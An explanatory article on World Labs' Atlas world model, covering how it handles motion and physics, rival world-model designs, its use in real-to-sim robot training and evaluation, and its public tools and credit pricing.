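One viewer of the launch-day demonstrations noticed that time always seemed frozen while the camera moved, and that the videos seemed to return to a real camera's view before time advanced again. The viewer wondered whether Atlas had trouble staying consistent over time, which would be surprising given how well it handled space.

Justin Johnson replied that Atlas can handle some motion. He pointed to cars driving through a New York made of candy and the waves in the one-minute video, but said the company planned to improve how Atlas handles motion.

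The cars and waves show that Atlas, unlike RTFM, isn't restricted to static scenes. But errors in their motion would be fairly hard to notice, because a car continuing along its lane looks natural at many speeds, and few viewers could tell if a wave broke in the wrong place. The examples also don't require one object to react to another.

Letting the skateboarder move while the camera swings would be harder. Each new frame would show a slightly later moment, so Atlas would also need the phones' pictures from that moment. It would also have to keep the details it invented consistent between frames. If it put a number 7 on the back of the jacket in one frame, the next would need the same 7 in a new position, with the cloth folded differently. The previous generated frame would help, but the jacket would have moved since then.

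Atlas would therefore need to distinguish two views of the same moment from views of two different moments. The launch post mentions no time stamps, but Atlas could perhaps infer the time from the order of the images or from their content.

Neither of World Labs' published benchmarks measures motion. A model could do well on both if every object it generated stood perfectly still.

### Looking right and being right

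A moving scene can be wrong in several ways. Suppose a camera circles a ball lying on a table. If the ball drifts across the table for no reason, the geometry is inconsistent. If it rolls off the edge and floats, the motion is implausible. A fall can also look natural but be physically inaccurate, which matters when someone needs to know where the ball will land.

If the table has height h and the ball leaves it horizontally at speed v, the time t that it takes to fall and the distance d that it travels from the table are, ignoring air resistance:

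t = √(2h / g)

d = vt

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. With a height of 80 centimetres and a speed of 1 metre per second, the ball takes 0.40 seconds to fall and lands 40 centimetres from the table. At 24 frames a second, the fall lasts about ten frames.

If a video model stretched the fall to 14 frames, the ball would land 58 centimetres away, as if gravity were less than half its real strength. Many viewers would accept the clip, perhaps taking it for slight slow motion. A robot that had learned to catch from such clips would reach 18 centimetres too far.

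One correct clip wouldn't show that a model has learned physics. If a ball rolls off an edge twice as fast, it should take the same time to fall but land twice as far away. To test this, researchers would start a model from the same picture several times, change only the push, and compare the landing points with the calculated ones. This would be hard with Atlas because none of its documented inputs specifies a force. A user could write "push the ball harder" in a text prompt, but World Labs hasn't shown that Atlas would respond correctly.

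Some outcomes aren't visible in the picture at all. A box that slides across a floor at speed v stops after a distance of:

d = v² / (2μg)

The friction coefficient μ describes how strongly the floor resists the sliding. Sliding at an initial 1 metre per second, the box stops after 26 centimetres if μ is 0.2 and after 10 centimetres if it is 0.5. Two floors with those values can look identical in a photograph. A model can generate a plausible slide for either, but it needs μ or a recording of the box in motion to determine which is correct.

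A system can also do well on ordinary examples while modeling the world poorly. Huxiu describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a language model on turn-by-turn taxi directions in New York. The model gave sensible routes but did badly when it had to make a detour. It had learned what directions usually look like without learning a reliable map of the streets.

The experiment used text, so it isn't direct evidence about Atlas, but it shows why a gallery of good videos is weak evidence of physical knowledge. A model's training videos may include thousands of balls rolling off tables, so a better test would put something unusual in the way, such as a ramp that should send the ball back.

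### What happens out of view

Video models are known to change things that go out of view. Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models* gives the example of a dog that runs behind a love seat and loses its collar. When the camera pans back, the love seat has become a sofa. The magazine attributes this partly to the models predicting what is most likely to look right next, without a clearly defined model of the world that they keep up to date.

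Vincent Sitzmann, who leads a research group on scene representation at MIT, calls the memory failure the goldfish problem. *The Revolutionary Implications of World Models* (Woods, 2026) gives an example from a playable version of Minecraft that the startup Decart built with a video model. A player who turned away from a mountain could turn back to find that it had vanished or changed shape.

Atlas has a good remedy for the mountain. When the player turns back, context juggling can return the earlier views to the context.

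This works because mountains don't move. If a toy train is circling a track at half a metre per second and the camera turns away for ten seconds, the train travels 5 metres. The retrieved frame shows the train's old position, so Atlas would have to infer the new one. An ordinary simulator avoids this problem by updating the train's position even when it is out of view.

Retrieval can also return outdated frames. If someone moves a chair from the table to the window, the context may contain older frames showing it at the table and newer ones showing it at the window. Both sets have accurate camera poses. A program that chooses frames only by how close their camera poses are to the current one could return the old frames, and the chair would jump back to the table.

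A developer could instead give the model a learned 3D representation that changes over time, and use the camera only to select which part of it to draw. The train would then keep moving when it was out of view. World Labs describes Atlas's context as a sequence of images and other inputs, with no separate record of the scene that changes between frames.

### Generated worlds that respond to players

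Google and the video company Runway put more emphasis on letting users act inside a generated world. In Project Genie, an early research prototype from Google Labs, a user creates a character and a landscape from text or images, then walks, rides, flies or drives through it. The program generates the surroundings as the character moves.

Sitzmann's group helped make this kind of model possible. A transformer that simply predicts the next pixels accumulates errors and soon produces images that look like noise. The group's training method, Diffusion Forcing, combines the stability of models that generate a whole clip at once with the open-ended generation of language models. Decart based its version of Minecraft on this method, and Woods calls Genie the "logical conclusion" of the work.

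Two days after World Labs announced Atlas, Runway presented a research preview that accepts a wider range of actions than Atlas does. Runway's *Introducing GWM Worlds 2* (2026) describes a system that generates 720p video with sound at 24 frames a second. While moving the camera, a user can type an action for any character, such as swinging a sword or answering a question, or for the whole scene, such as filling a room with water. Each new input continues the same world, so sessions have no preset length.

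Atlas's documented controls are narrower. Users choose which images to place in a scene and where the camera goes. World Labs says users of the real-time version control the camera, but doesn't mention them opening doors or moving furniture. For a film-maker planning a shot, exact camera control may matter more than the ability to add a flood to the scene. In a game where the player has to open a door, Atlas would need other software to handle the door.

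But more kinds of action don't make the results physically correct. Filling a room 4 metres by 5 metres to a depth of half a metre takes 10,000 litres of water. A generated room can fill in five seconds without any water source, and a player may enjoy it more that way. But an engineer who wants to know whether a drain can handle the water needs the volume and the flow rate.

*From Pixels to States* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes worlds that respond coherently to players as a long-standing goal of computer graphics, games and AI, and treats video models as a way to approach that goal by learning from data. Coherence is a reasonable standard for games, which often have their own physical rules. A game can let a character jump five metres as long as the jump works the same way every time.

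### Predicting representations instead of pixels

Yann LeCun thinks a machine doesn't need to generate pictures of the future. LeCun won the Turing Award in 2018 and was Meta's chief scientist for basic AI research for many years. According to Huxiu, he argued in a 2022 paper that world models are the foundation for systems that reason, plan and act in the real world. In his view, a system that can't foresee the consequences of its actions hardly counts as an agent.

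LeCun's preferred design is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder E turns each image into a compact representation, and a predictor P estimates how that representation will change after an action. If xₜ is the current image and aₜ is the action, a simple form of training reduces this error:

‖P(E(xₜ), aₜ) − E(xₜ₊₁)‖²

A JEPA never has to produce the next image, so it can leave out irrelevant details and use its computation on what matters to the task. *Recap* (2025) gives the example of a self-driving car, which doesn't need to predict how every leaf on a tree will move to know that it should stop at a red light.

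Atlas also works with compressed images, but its decoder has to turn each latent back into a full picture, so the latent must keep details such as leaves. A film shot needs that detail, but most of it is unnecessary for driving a car through a junction.

Leaving things out is also risky. If the encoder gave every image the same representation, such as a row of zeros, the predictor could reach zero error even though the model had learned nothing. Developers can add rules to prevent this, but *Should we predict pixels for world models in robotics?* identifies a deeper problem, which is that the features that are easy for a JEPA to predict may not be the ones a robot needs. For example, it might represent the workbench, which never moves, but leave out the small screw the robot is supposed to pick up.

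LeCun has since left Meta and raised about a billion dollars for a company based on this idea, according to *What Should a Robot Dream About?*. SiliconANGLE lists the company, AMI Labs, among World Labs' strong competitors. In 2025 LeCun predicted that world models would become the dominant AI architecture within three to five years, and that nobody in their right mind would then use today's kind of language model.

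So far, video models lead in robotics. *What Should a Robot Dream About?* is sympathetic to LeCun's approach but points out that the most capable robot world models of 2026 are video models. They benefit from training on video from across the internet, which a robotics lab could never collect. *Should we predict pixels for world models in robotics?* expects video models to stay ahead for two or three years, especially in short tasks where a robot handles objects. Neither predicts which approach will lead in the longer term.

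LeCun's argument is a weak objection to using Atlas for film or 3D capture, where the customer wants the picture or the geometry itself. It matters more for World Labs' ambitions in robotics. If a robot can choose its next movement from a compact representation, generating a detailed video first may waste computation.

### Does learning to draw a cup teach a model to push it?

Fei-Fei Li bases her case for spatial intelligence on the idea that seeing, simulating and acting require much the same knowledge. World models learn the patterns of space and time, much as language models learn the patterns of text. Li made the general argument in a November 2025 essay, and the June taxonomy develops it with the example of a cup. A model that can draw the cup from any angle should, in principle, also be able to simulate what happens when it is pushed and plan how a hand could pick it up. The eventual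 goal is one model that can do all three.

Li's argument is convincing for geometry. The shape of a cup's handle determines how the cup looks from behind, where another object would touch it and where fingers could fit. Atlas supports this part of the argument because the same network produces both video frames and accurate depth maps.

This argument is less convincing for physics. A program can draw a cup perfectly without any information about its weight. Videos do contain some of this information, since full and empty cups move differently when people lift them. Learning about weight would therefore help a model predict such videos, but it would help very little if the model were trained mostly on footage from a camera moving through still rooms. World Labs hasn't said how much of Atlas's training data shows moving objects.

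World Labs acknowledges several of these difficulties. Data with explicit 3D geometry, materials and physical properties are orders of magnitude scarcer than internet video, and training a model to produce beautiful output can reduce its precision, which robots need. Generated geometry can also look right but cause nonsensical physics because its scale is wrong. If a reconstruction doubles the size of a kitchen, every view looks the same, but a 0.8-metre table becomes 1.6 metres high. In a physics engine, a ball would then take 0.57 seconds to fall from the table instead of 0.40.

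Sitzmann is more optimistic about learning physics from video. He regards video models as the first glimpse of a universal simulator, and says that writing physics simulators by hand "just doesn't work". That last claim is too sweeping for solid objects. World Labs' Marble, for instance, exports collision meshes so that physics engines can use its scenes. His case is stronger when cloth, liquids and solid objects interact, because conventional simulation then needs far more computation.

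He also recognises that a video model outputs only pixels, and "pixels don't control a robot". His group's Large Video Planner is one attempt to turn video into robot movements. The researchers give it a picture of a desk and ask it to pick up a mug, and it generates a video of a person doing so. Software then tracks the hand in the video and transfers its path to a robot. Sitzmann calls this only a first step. World Labs hasn't shown Atlas doing anything similar.

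Sitzmann and World Labs disagree most clearly about explicit 3D. He expects world models to go directly from perception to action without separate steps such as 3D reconstruction, whereas World Labs built camera poses and depth maps into Atlas. Brown University's *The flavor of the bittersweet lesson for computer vision* (2026) objects that Sitzmann treats action as the only purpose of computer vision. For example, an architect who photographs a house before renovating it wants the 3D model itself.

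## What can Atlas do for training and testing robots?

Atlas can reconstruct the place where a robot will work and generate what the robot's cameras would see there, but it needs other software to calculate what happens when the robot touches something. By early December, nobody appeared to have published a trial of Atlas-generated data on a real robot. The evidence for the approach comes from other reconstruction systems, including one that World Labs bought six weeks before it launched Atlas.

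### Why robot developers copy real places

A policy is the program that controls a robot, usually a neural network that turns camera images, and often a written instruction, into movements. Policies learn from examples, which are scarce. Language models learn from text already online, but robot developers often have to record examples by steering a real robot through the task. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) adds that even internet video doesn't systematically cover the robot positions, physical properties and failures that a reliable policy has to handle.

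Testing is slow too. If each attempt takes a minute and putting the objects back takes another, 1,000 attempts take 33 hours. With only 50 attempts, a measured success rate of 80% has a 95% confidence interval of about 69% to 91%, so a developer can't tell whether a new version that scores 85% is really better. With 1,000 attempts, the interval shrinks to about 78% to 82%.

Simulators can run thousands of attempts cheaply, but a generic one can be poor at predicting how well a policy will work on real robots. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang et al., 2025) tested four policies on real robots and in LIBERO, a widely used simulated benchmark. Nearly all succeeded 90% to 95% of the time in LIBERO, but some did well on the real robots and others did badly.

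Real-to-sim is meant to solve this by building the simulation from recordings of a real place or task. A company that wants a robot to clear tables in its canteen can then test policies in a copy of that canteen.

### Navigation from 24 frames

For its launch demonstration, World Labs filmed two large spaces with a phone and reconstructed each from 24 video frames. It then simulated several kinds of robots moving along different paths. Atlas generated the colour and depth images that cameras on the robots' bodies would record.

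To test a navigation policy this way, the program would repeat three steps: Atlas generates the view from the robot's current position, the policy picks a movement, and the simulator works out the camera pose for the next view. The demonstration tested a policy only if the robots chose their movements from the generated images, and World Labs doesn't say whether they did that or followed paths someone had drawn beforehand.

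The loop also needs geometry that the robot can collide with. Atlas can generate a view from any pose, including one on the far side of a wall, so other software has to stop the robot at the wall. For a legged robot, a physics engine also has to calculate whether its feet slip.

Using 24 frames would save a lot of work. For *EmbodiedSplat* (2025), Chhablani, Ye and colleagues spent 20 to 30 minutes recording each classroom, lounge or meeting room with an iPhone that also measured depth, and used 1,000 frames from each recording. They trained policies in the reconstructions to find the spot shown in a photograph. On a real robot, these policies succeeded 20 percentage points more often than one trained only on a large collection of scanned homes, and 40 points more often than one trained only on computer-designed homes.

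The result shows that phone recordings can be good enough for navigation training, at least in spaces of one to three rooms, but it doesn't show that 24 frames without measured depth would be enough. *NavGSim* (2026) points out that navigation simulators often have to cover several rooms or a whole floor. Errors can build up more across these larger spaces.

In *Wanderland*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) found serious errors when larger spaces were reconstructed from images alone. They scanned streets, plazas and buildings with a handheld device that combines cameras with a laser scanner, typically covering 5,000 to 10,000 square metres at a time. When they gave only the images to MUSt3R, a neural network for 3D reconstruction, its estimates of the camera positions were off by an average of 7.8 metres. They concluded that image-only reconstructions are unreliable for testing navigation, partly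 because their scale is wrong and their collision meshes are fragmented.

Liu and colleagues didn't test Atlas, which may do better. Splats look worse when a robot leaves the route that the camera took, so their own system uses a generative model to add training views farther and farther from that route. It still takes the collision mesh from the laser scan. Atlas could generate these extra views for a simulator whose walls come from measurements.

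### Manipulation needs a physics engine

The second launch demonstration involved robots handling objects. World Labs says that, from a few casual recordings, Atlas "aids in building" a simulation of how the objects move and interact. The examples included rigid, jointed and soft objects. Users can then change the objects, their positions, the robot's motion, the lighting and the background.

World Labs hasn't said which parts of this simulation come from Atlas. Zhang, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions*, describe two parts that any such simulator needs, a dynamics model that updates the state of the world and an appearance model that draws what the cameras see. These match the simulator and the renderer in World Labs' taxonomy. Atlas is suited to drawing the images and supplying the shape of the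 surroundings, while updating the state is normally the job of a physics engine. For a robot that lifts a mug from a kitchen table, the work would probably divide like this:

| Task | What does it |
|---|---|
| Reconstruct the kitchen | Atlas |
| Supply the mug's weight, friction and solid shape | Measurements, estimates or other models |
| Calculate the grip, the lift and any slip | Physics engine |
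| Draw the robot's camera images | Atlas or a splat renderer |

World Labs divided the work similarly with its earlier model, Marble. In a project with the simulation company Lightwheel, it turned a 360-degree image into a splat scene and loaded it into NVIDIA's Isaac Sim. The team then added robots, physics-ready objects, tasks and rules for scoring the tasks.

A video model that predicts the next frame from the robot's action could in theory replace the physics engine. Jain and colleagues tried this with the open-source model Ctrl-World, but it often hallucinated when the robot touched an object, and the resulting scores put the policies in the wrong order. Atlas has no documented input for robot actions, so it is even less ready to replace a physics engine on its own.

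Once the simulation works, creating variations takes little extra work. Five mugs, ten starting positions, four kinds of lighting and five backgrounds give 1,000 combinations. But any error in the simulated physics, such as a table that is too slippery, will be present in all of them.

### SceniX and the loop from reality to simulation and back

On 21 July, World Labs announced in *Advancing Spatial Intelligence for Robotics* (2026) that it had bought SceniX, a robotics company founded by the Columbia University researchers Yunzhu Li and Changxi Zheng. A week later, World Labs published results from SceniX's system, which it calls real-to-sim-to-real. These experiments predate the launch of Atlas, and World Labs doesn't attribute any of them to Atlas.

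The process starts with a real task, such as packing a box with two robot arms. The team records the robot, its cameras, the surroundings, the objects and demonstrations of the task, then builds an interactive copy. Since nobody knows the exact weight of the box or the friction of its flaps, the system combines different modelling techniques depending on what matters for the task.

World Labs has not disclosed the details of these techniques, but the paper by Zhang and colleagues, who include both founders of SceniX, describes one way to build such a simulation. They scanned the robot's workspace with a phone app that produces splats. To model a plush toy, they filmed a person handling it and represented the toy as many points joined by springs. A program adjusted the springs' stiffness until the simulated toy moved like the one in the video. The splats then followed the moving points, so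 the toy looked real as it bent.

Next, the World Labs team checks the copy by sending the same fixed sequence of movements to the real and simulated robots. Neither robot reacts to its camera images, because a good policy that adjusts to them can hide an error in the simulation. If the simulated box slides too far, the policy may reach farther, but a fixed sequence would miss the box and expose the error.

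The team then trains a policy in many variations of the simulation, changing the clutter, lighting, camera positions and physical properties. It tests the policy in simulation, looks for conditions in which the policy fails, and generates more training examples of them. The team tries only the most promising versions of the policy on the real robot, and can use the results to correct the simulation.

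World Labs says it trained the policies in its demonstrations entirely in simulation, although it used recordings of the real tasks to build the simulations. Five of the policies ran on real robots for an hour without human help:

| Robot | Task |
|---|---|
| RB-Y1 | Routing a power cord around a refrigerator with two arms |
| YAM | Routing, plugging in and unplugging cables |
| Flexiv | Moving test tubes |
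| xArm | Picking single markers out of clutter |
| xArm | Picking single pencils out of clutter |

The cables are the most impressive part because they bend and stay in contact with the robot throughout the task. But World Labs doesn't report the number of attempts, so it is hard to estimate a failure rate from an hour without help. If a robot made 120 attempts in that hour and none failed, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 2.5%, using the standard 95% limit of 3/n for n attempts without a failure. At that rate, a warehouse that handles 10,000 items a day would have about 250 failures a day.

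World Labs also tested whether the simulation could predict which policies would work best. A two-armed robot called ALOHA had to pass a cube from one arm to the other. The team ran each policy checkpoint 2,000 times in simulation and 100 times on the real robot. The cube started inside the area covered in training for half of the trials and outside it for the rest.

According to World Labs, the simulation ranked the policies in the same order as tests on the real robot and showed similar areas of success and failure. In one example, the policy gripped the cube close to its edge and almost dropped it, in simulation and in reality. The real results are much less precise than the simulated ones because each is based on 50 trials instead of 1,000, so the test can confirm large differences between policies but not small ones.

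World Labs says this was the first time that policies trained entirely in simulation had worked directly on diverse robots and tasks while simulated tests also predicted real performance. That claim is doubtful, because *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026), which Fei-Fei Li co-wrote, had reported both results on two kinds of robot a month earlier. Its simulation-trained policies succeeded 99% of the time at putting a pot on a stove and 100% of the time at stacking dishes. World Labs did show more kinds of robots, and its cable tasks go beyond the rigid and jointed objects that *SimFoundry* covers.

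### Do simulated results predict real ones?

Researchers usually answer this with the Pearson correlation, r. If xᵢ is the score of policy i in simulation, yᵢ is its score on the real robot, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages, then:

r = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)² · Σᵢ (yᵢ − ȳ)²)

A value of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising line, and 0 means there is no linear relationship. The simulated scores can be wrong even when the correlation is high. If three policies succeed 40%, 60% and 80% of the time in simulation but 20%, 30% and 40% in reality, r is 1. A developer could use that simulation to choose the best policy, but not to promise a customer an 80% success rate. In one example from the project page of Ranawaka and colleagues, a policy succeeded 28% of the time in simulation and 16% in reality.

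Most of the best studies report correlations of about 0.9. Unusually, *Measuring Asset and Scene Reconstruction Effects in Real-to-Sim Robot Evaluation* (Verma, Cilio and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed the same robot workstation in two ways and compared both with reality.

| Study | What the researchers compared | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Chhablani and colleagues | Navigation in rooms scanned by phone | 0.87 to 0.97 |
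| Zhang and colleagues | Three tasks, four kinds of policy, 16 to 27 trials per checkpoint | 0.90 to 0.94 |
| Jain and colleagues | Six scenes, four policies, 480 real trials | 0.90 on average, 0.81 at worst |
| Ranawaka and colleagues | Seven tasks, five kinds of policy | 0.91 on average |
| Verma and colleagues | Five tasks, two policies, 200 real trials | 0.90 and 0.51 |

Some of these correlations are based on very few points. Jain and colleagues compared four policies per scene, and a correlation of 0.9 from four points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.45 to 1.00. Correlations of at least 0.81 in all six scenes are more convincing than any single result, but the scenes aren't independent tests because the same four policies appear in each. One very good or very bad policy could raise the correlation in every scene.

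Simulation results also depend on how researchers prepare the policies. Jain and colleagues found that small visual differences, such as missing shadows between objects, could change how a policy behaved in simulation, so they trained every policy further on about 350 simulated demonstrations from other scenes. When Ranawaka and colleagues tested Jain's system without this step, its correlation was below 0.32, compared with 0.91 for their own system.

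*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three existing simulators with real robots, using 11,800 simulated trials and 1,115 real ones. The average correlations between simulated and real results were 0.40, 0.73 and 0.79, and a little extra training in the best simulator raised its correlation to 0.88. Unfamiliar objects reduced the real robots' performance most, followed by changes in layout. Only the best simulator reproduced this order, so a developer using one of the others might have worked on the wrong weakness.

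None of these studies used Atlas, and World Labs' posts between the launch and 12 November include no report of a robot trial. The studies show that reconstructions can be good enough to choose between policies, so Atlas could plausibly help. But the studies relied on more frames, measured scale, estimated physical properties or some combination of these. A direct test would train one navigation policy in an Atlas reconstruction of a building and another in a conventional scan of it, then run both in the real building.

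### How a wrong simulation misleads a robot

Suppose a hospital films its corridors for a delivery robot but misses a side passage. If Atlas fills the opening with a wall, the policy may learn to take a long detour. It would be more dangerous if Atlas generated level floor where there is really a staircase going down, because the policy could cross it safely thousands of times in simulation and get a perfect score.

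The robot's simulated sensors wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the generated depth image can show the same nonexistent floor as the colour image. Generated depth may also be more complete than a real camera's. Liu and colleagues note that ordinary depth cameras fail outdoors because of sunlight. A policy that always gets complete depth images in simulation could come to depend on readings that its real camera can't provide.

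An error in scale can make a route look possible when it isn't. If a reconstruction is 10% too large, an 80-centimetre doorway becomes 88 centimetres wide. A robot 84 centimetres wide would fit through the simulated doorway but not the real one.

Smaller errors matter when a robot has to grasp something. At Atlas's average benchmark error of about 2.5%, a tabletop 80 centimetres below a camera would be off by 2 centimetres. If the simulated table is 2 centimetres too high, a policy trained in that simulation may close the real gripper above a block that is 1.5 centimetres tall. A wrist camera could help the policy correct its aim if the policy has been trained to use it.

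The same error on a wall behind the table would probably do no harm. *ReVeal* (2026) criticises standard geometry scores for counting errors in parts of the scene that don't affect the task. It also warns that two images can be similar by the usual measures but look different to a robot policy. Atlas's low average error in 3D reconstruction is therefore encouraging, but it doesn't establish that a robot can use the result.

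Wrong friction can ruin a grasp even when the geometry is perfect. If two fingers each press on an object of mass m with force N, friction can hold it up only if:

N ≥ mg / (2μ)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ is the friction coefficient. Holding a half-kilogram bottle requires about 5 newtons per finger if μ is 0.5, but about 12 if the bottle is wet and μ is 0.2. A policy that learned to squeeze with 6 newtons when μ was 0.5 would drop the wet bottle.

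Verma and colleagues show how much such details can matter. Their simpler reconstruction used Isaac Sim's default friction and density for every object. It also used solid shapes that filled in the hollows of bowls and mugs, even though the objects still looked hollow to the camera. Their more careful version had hollow bowls, estimated weights and friction, and a scale based on a printed board of known size. Average scores on three of the tasks were:

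| Task and policy | Real robot | Simpler version | Careful version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking bowls, MolmoAct2 (out of 50) | 29.75 | 16.75 | 25.75 |
| Moving a steel cup, π0.5 (out of 10) | 3.65 | 0.25 | 3.75 |
| Stacking blocks, MolmoAct2 (out of 30) | 3.50 | 12.75 | 7.75 |

The simpler version made the bowls and the cup too hard but the blocks too easy, so a developer couldn't correct its scores by adding a fixed amount. Across the ten combinations of task and policy, the average error was 17.5 percentage points for the simpler version and 7.0 for the careful one. The difference in correlation was less certain, with a 95% interval from −0.08 to 0.87.

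The researchers changed the shapes, textures, scale, physics and background at once, so the experiment can't show which change helped most. They work for Kaedim, whose software produced the careful version, though an outside firm ran and graded the real trials.

Zhang and colleagues did separate some of these effects. When they gave every spring in the plush toy the same stiffness, the correlation for packing it fell from 0.94 to 0.69. For pushing a T-shaped block, using the wrong friction lowered the correlation only from 0.92 to 0.91, but leaving the colours uncorrected lowered it to 0.53, because the robot saw the block differently and pushed it the wrong way. Atlas could cause the same problem if it makes a scene slightly warmer or brighter than the robot's camera does, even though a film-maker might prefer the result.

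Varying the simulation can protect a policy from some of these errors. If a bottle's friction is uncertain, developers can train with values from 0.2 to 0.6 so that the policy learns a grip that works across that range. This works only for properties they know are uncertain. They wouldn't vary the position of an invented wall unless they knew Atlas had invented it, so they would need to compare the reconstruction with the original video before training a robot in it.

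## Who can use Atlas, how fast does it run and what does it cost?

Atlas has been open to the public since 12 November 2026. New users get 10,000 free credits, enough for 200 generated frames or two complete splat scenes. A separate demo called Frameboy streams a faster version of Atlas at up to 15 frames a second. The chip maker AMD has owned World Labs since 13 November.

### From early access to open sign-up

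World Labs announced Atlas on 1 September in a post that linked to a form for requesting early access. The company also said Atlas would power future versions of Marble, its earlier generator of 3D worlds. On 5 November it let everyone try Atlas through Frameboy, but only in a preset list of scenes. Viewfinder, the web app in which people build scenes from their own pictures, was still in closed beta with a waiting list.

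A week later, World Labs opened Viewfinder and three other tools on one website. It also released a developer API, which lets other software send requests to Atlas. World Labs says developers can use the API to add Atlas to existing tools such as Blender, a free 3D program.

Users have to verify a phone number to log in. ifanr, which is based in China, received the code on a Chinese number. It advises readers to choose the United States or Canada as their region so that everything works properly, which suggests that some functions may be unavailable to people who choose other countries.

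Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, called the release the biggest step in 3D generation and reconstruction since generative AI took off. His firm co-led World Labs' 2024 funding, so he had a financial interest in the company's success.

### What each tool takes in and puts out

| Tool | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Viewfinder | Up to 64 images (JPG, PNG, WEBP or HEIC) | New views, video (MP4) or splats (PLY or SPZ) |
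| Chisel | Written instructions, images, documents, web pages or 3D models (GLB, glTF, OBJ or FBX) | Images or splats |
| Relight | A splat scene | The same scene with new lighting and shadows |
| Splats to Mesh | A splat scene | A textured triangle mesh (GLB) |

Viewfinder is the most direct way to use Atlas. Someone with a photograph of a living room can ask for the view from the window toward the sofa, or render a video along a chosen camera path. Viewfinder accepts HEIC, the format in which iPhones normally save pictures, so iPhone owners don't have to convert anything. The limit of 64 images allows eight pictures of each room in an eight-room house.

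Chisel is for people who need a particular layout. A generated living room may look good but have a hallway too narrow for the planned shot. In Chisel, the user first builds the room from plain blocks, a step game developers call grayboxing, and then has Atlas add materials, light and style. ifanr describes a demonstration in which a World Labs developer changed the visual style freely while the walls stayed in place. The same two rooms could become a log cabin and then a space station, with the door in the same spot.

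World Labs built Atlas to accept depth maps, which would be a natural way to give it such a layout. Software has the exact position of each block, so it can calculate the distance from any camera to every visible surface. If a plain box stands 3 metres away, the depth map specifies an object at that distance, and the text prompt can make it a wooden chest or a control panel.

Relight addresses a weakness of ordinary splats, which normally store the colours that the cameras recorded, including the effects of light. A patch of sunlight on a wooden floor becomes a group of pale splats that stay pale when a game switches to night. To relight the room convincingly, software has to work out how much of that brightness came from the sun and how much from the wood. It can easily mistake a pale rug for a sunlit floor, so the result is worth checking under more than one kind of light.

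Users can also chain the tools. A game developer might photograph a workshop, reconstruct it in Viewfinder, export the splats and convert them to a mesh. Any mistake carries through to the later steps, so if Viewfinder puts a workbench 20 centimetres too far from the wall, it will be in the same wrong place in the mesh.

### Trying Chisel with a doodle

ifanr tested Chisel on a drawing made to look like a notebook doodle, with small houses, a big tree, a smiling sun and a winding path. An AI had generated the drawing. Chisel first turned it into a more detailed reference picture. Its built-in agent, a program that plans and carries out a series of steps, then built a plain 3D model while the testers watched.

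The agent divided the buildings into blocks, cut out doors and windows, added signs and placed cameras. It also looked for and repaired objects that hung in the air or passed through each other. The result was a scene with several unobstructed camera positions and a choice of times of day, weather and moods. One click renders the view from every camera in the chosen style. The user can then ask for changes, such as a late-night food stall, or create a video that moves through the scene.

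Chisel's agent does much of this work, and according to ifanr's price list it runs on Gemini 4 Argon, a Google model, rather than on Atlas. An error such as a house on the wrong side of the path therefore probably comes from the agent, while smeared roof tiles probably come from Atlas.

The test shows that someone with no 3D skills can turn a sketch into a scene. It provides little evidence about accuracy, because a doodle has no correct 3D version.

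A new user could run a more informative test by taking five overlapping photographs of a room, giving Viewfinder four of them, and asking for the view from where the fifth was taken. This costs 50 credits. Comparing the result with the fifth photograph would show which objects Atlas had moved, changed or added.

### What the credits buy

ifanr reported these prices the day after the release:

| Item | Price in credits | What 10,000 free credits buy |
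|---|---|---|
| A frame in Viewfinder | 50 | 200 frames |
| A set of renders in Chisel | About 160 | 62 sets |
| A complete splat scene | 5,000 | 2 scenes |
| A million output tokens from Chisel's agent | 10,000 | A million tokens |

A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. If the agent produces 150,000 tokens while building a small street, that costs 1,500 credits. Three sets of renders add 480 and a splat scene adds 5,000, for a total of 6,980. The remaining free credits would buy 60 frames in Viewfinder. ifanr found the free allowance enough for a simple trial of the tools.

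A splat scene costs as much as 100 frames. Frames are cheaper for an illustrator who wants six views of a castle, which would cost 300 credits. Splats are better suited to a museum that wants visitors to wander around a reconstructed temple, since the visitors' own devices can draw unlimited views at no further charge.

The price in dollars is less certain. The older Marble API charged $1 for 1,250 credits, according to *Pricing*, a page in World Labs' developer documentation. At that rate, a Viewfinder frame would cost 4 cents, a set of Chisel renders 13 cents and a splat scene $4, and the free allowance would be worth $8. Atlas credits may have a different price. World Labs already sold separate credits for the Marble app and the Marble API, and customers couldn't spend app credits on the API.

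World Labs reported that worlds made through the API with one version of Marble had a median cost of $1.28 up to 25 June, and that none cost more than $2.48. A $4 Atlas scene would cost about three times that median. Exporting a high-quality mesh of a Marble world cost another $2.80.

Video could use up credits much faster. According to ifanr, rendering and video incur the larger charges, but its price list doesn't include video. If World Labs charged the Viewfinder price of 50 credits for every frame, a minute at 24 frames a second would cost 1,440 × 50 = 72,000 credits, or about $58 at the Marble rate. World Labs may charge less for a video frame than for a single picture, so it makes sense to render a two-second clip and check the charge before ordering a full minute.

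The same clip would also show the resolution. World Labs claimed at the launch that Atlas could generate up to a minute of video at 1440p, but the description of Viewfinder on its home page gives no maximum length or resolution. A film-maker who needs a continuous 1440p shot may not be able to make one with the public tool.

### Exploring a scene in real time

Atlas can take tens of seconds or even several minutes to generate a video. A user might place four cameras in a living room, wait two minutes and discover that the third one points at a blank wall. If the shot takes ten attempts, the user spends 20 minutes waiting. World Labs argues that such delays make people cautious, while a fast model lets them try bad ideas without losing much time.

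Frameboy removes most of the wait. The user steers a camera through a scene in a web browser while GPUs in a data centre generate the frames and stream them back. Some scenes are imaginary and started from a single image. Others are famous landmarks that World Labs reconstructed from photographs from several viewpoints. In Viewfinder, people can build a scene from their own pictures and explore it with the same streaming system.

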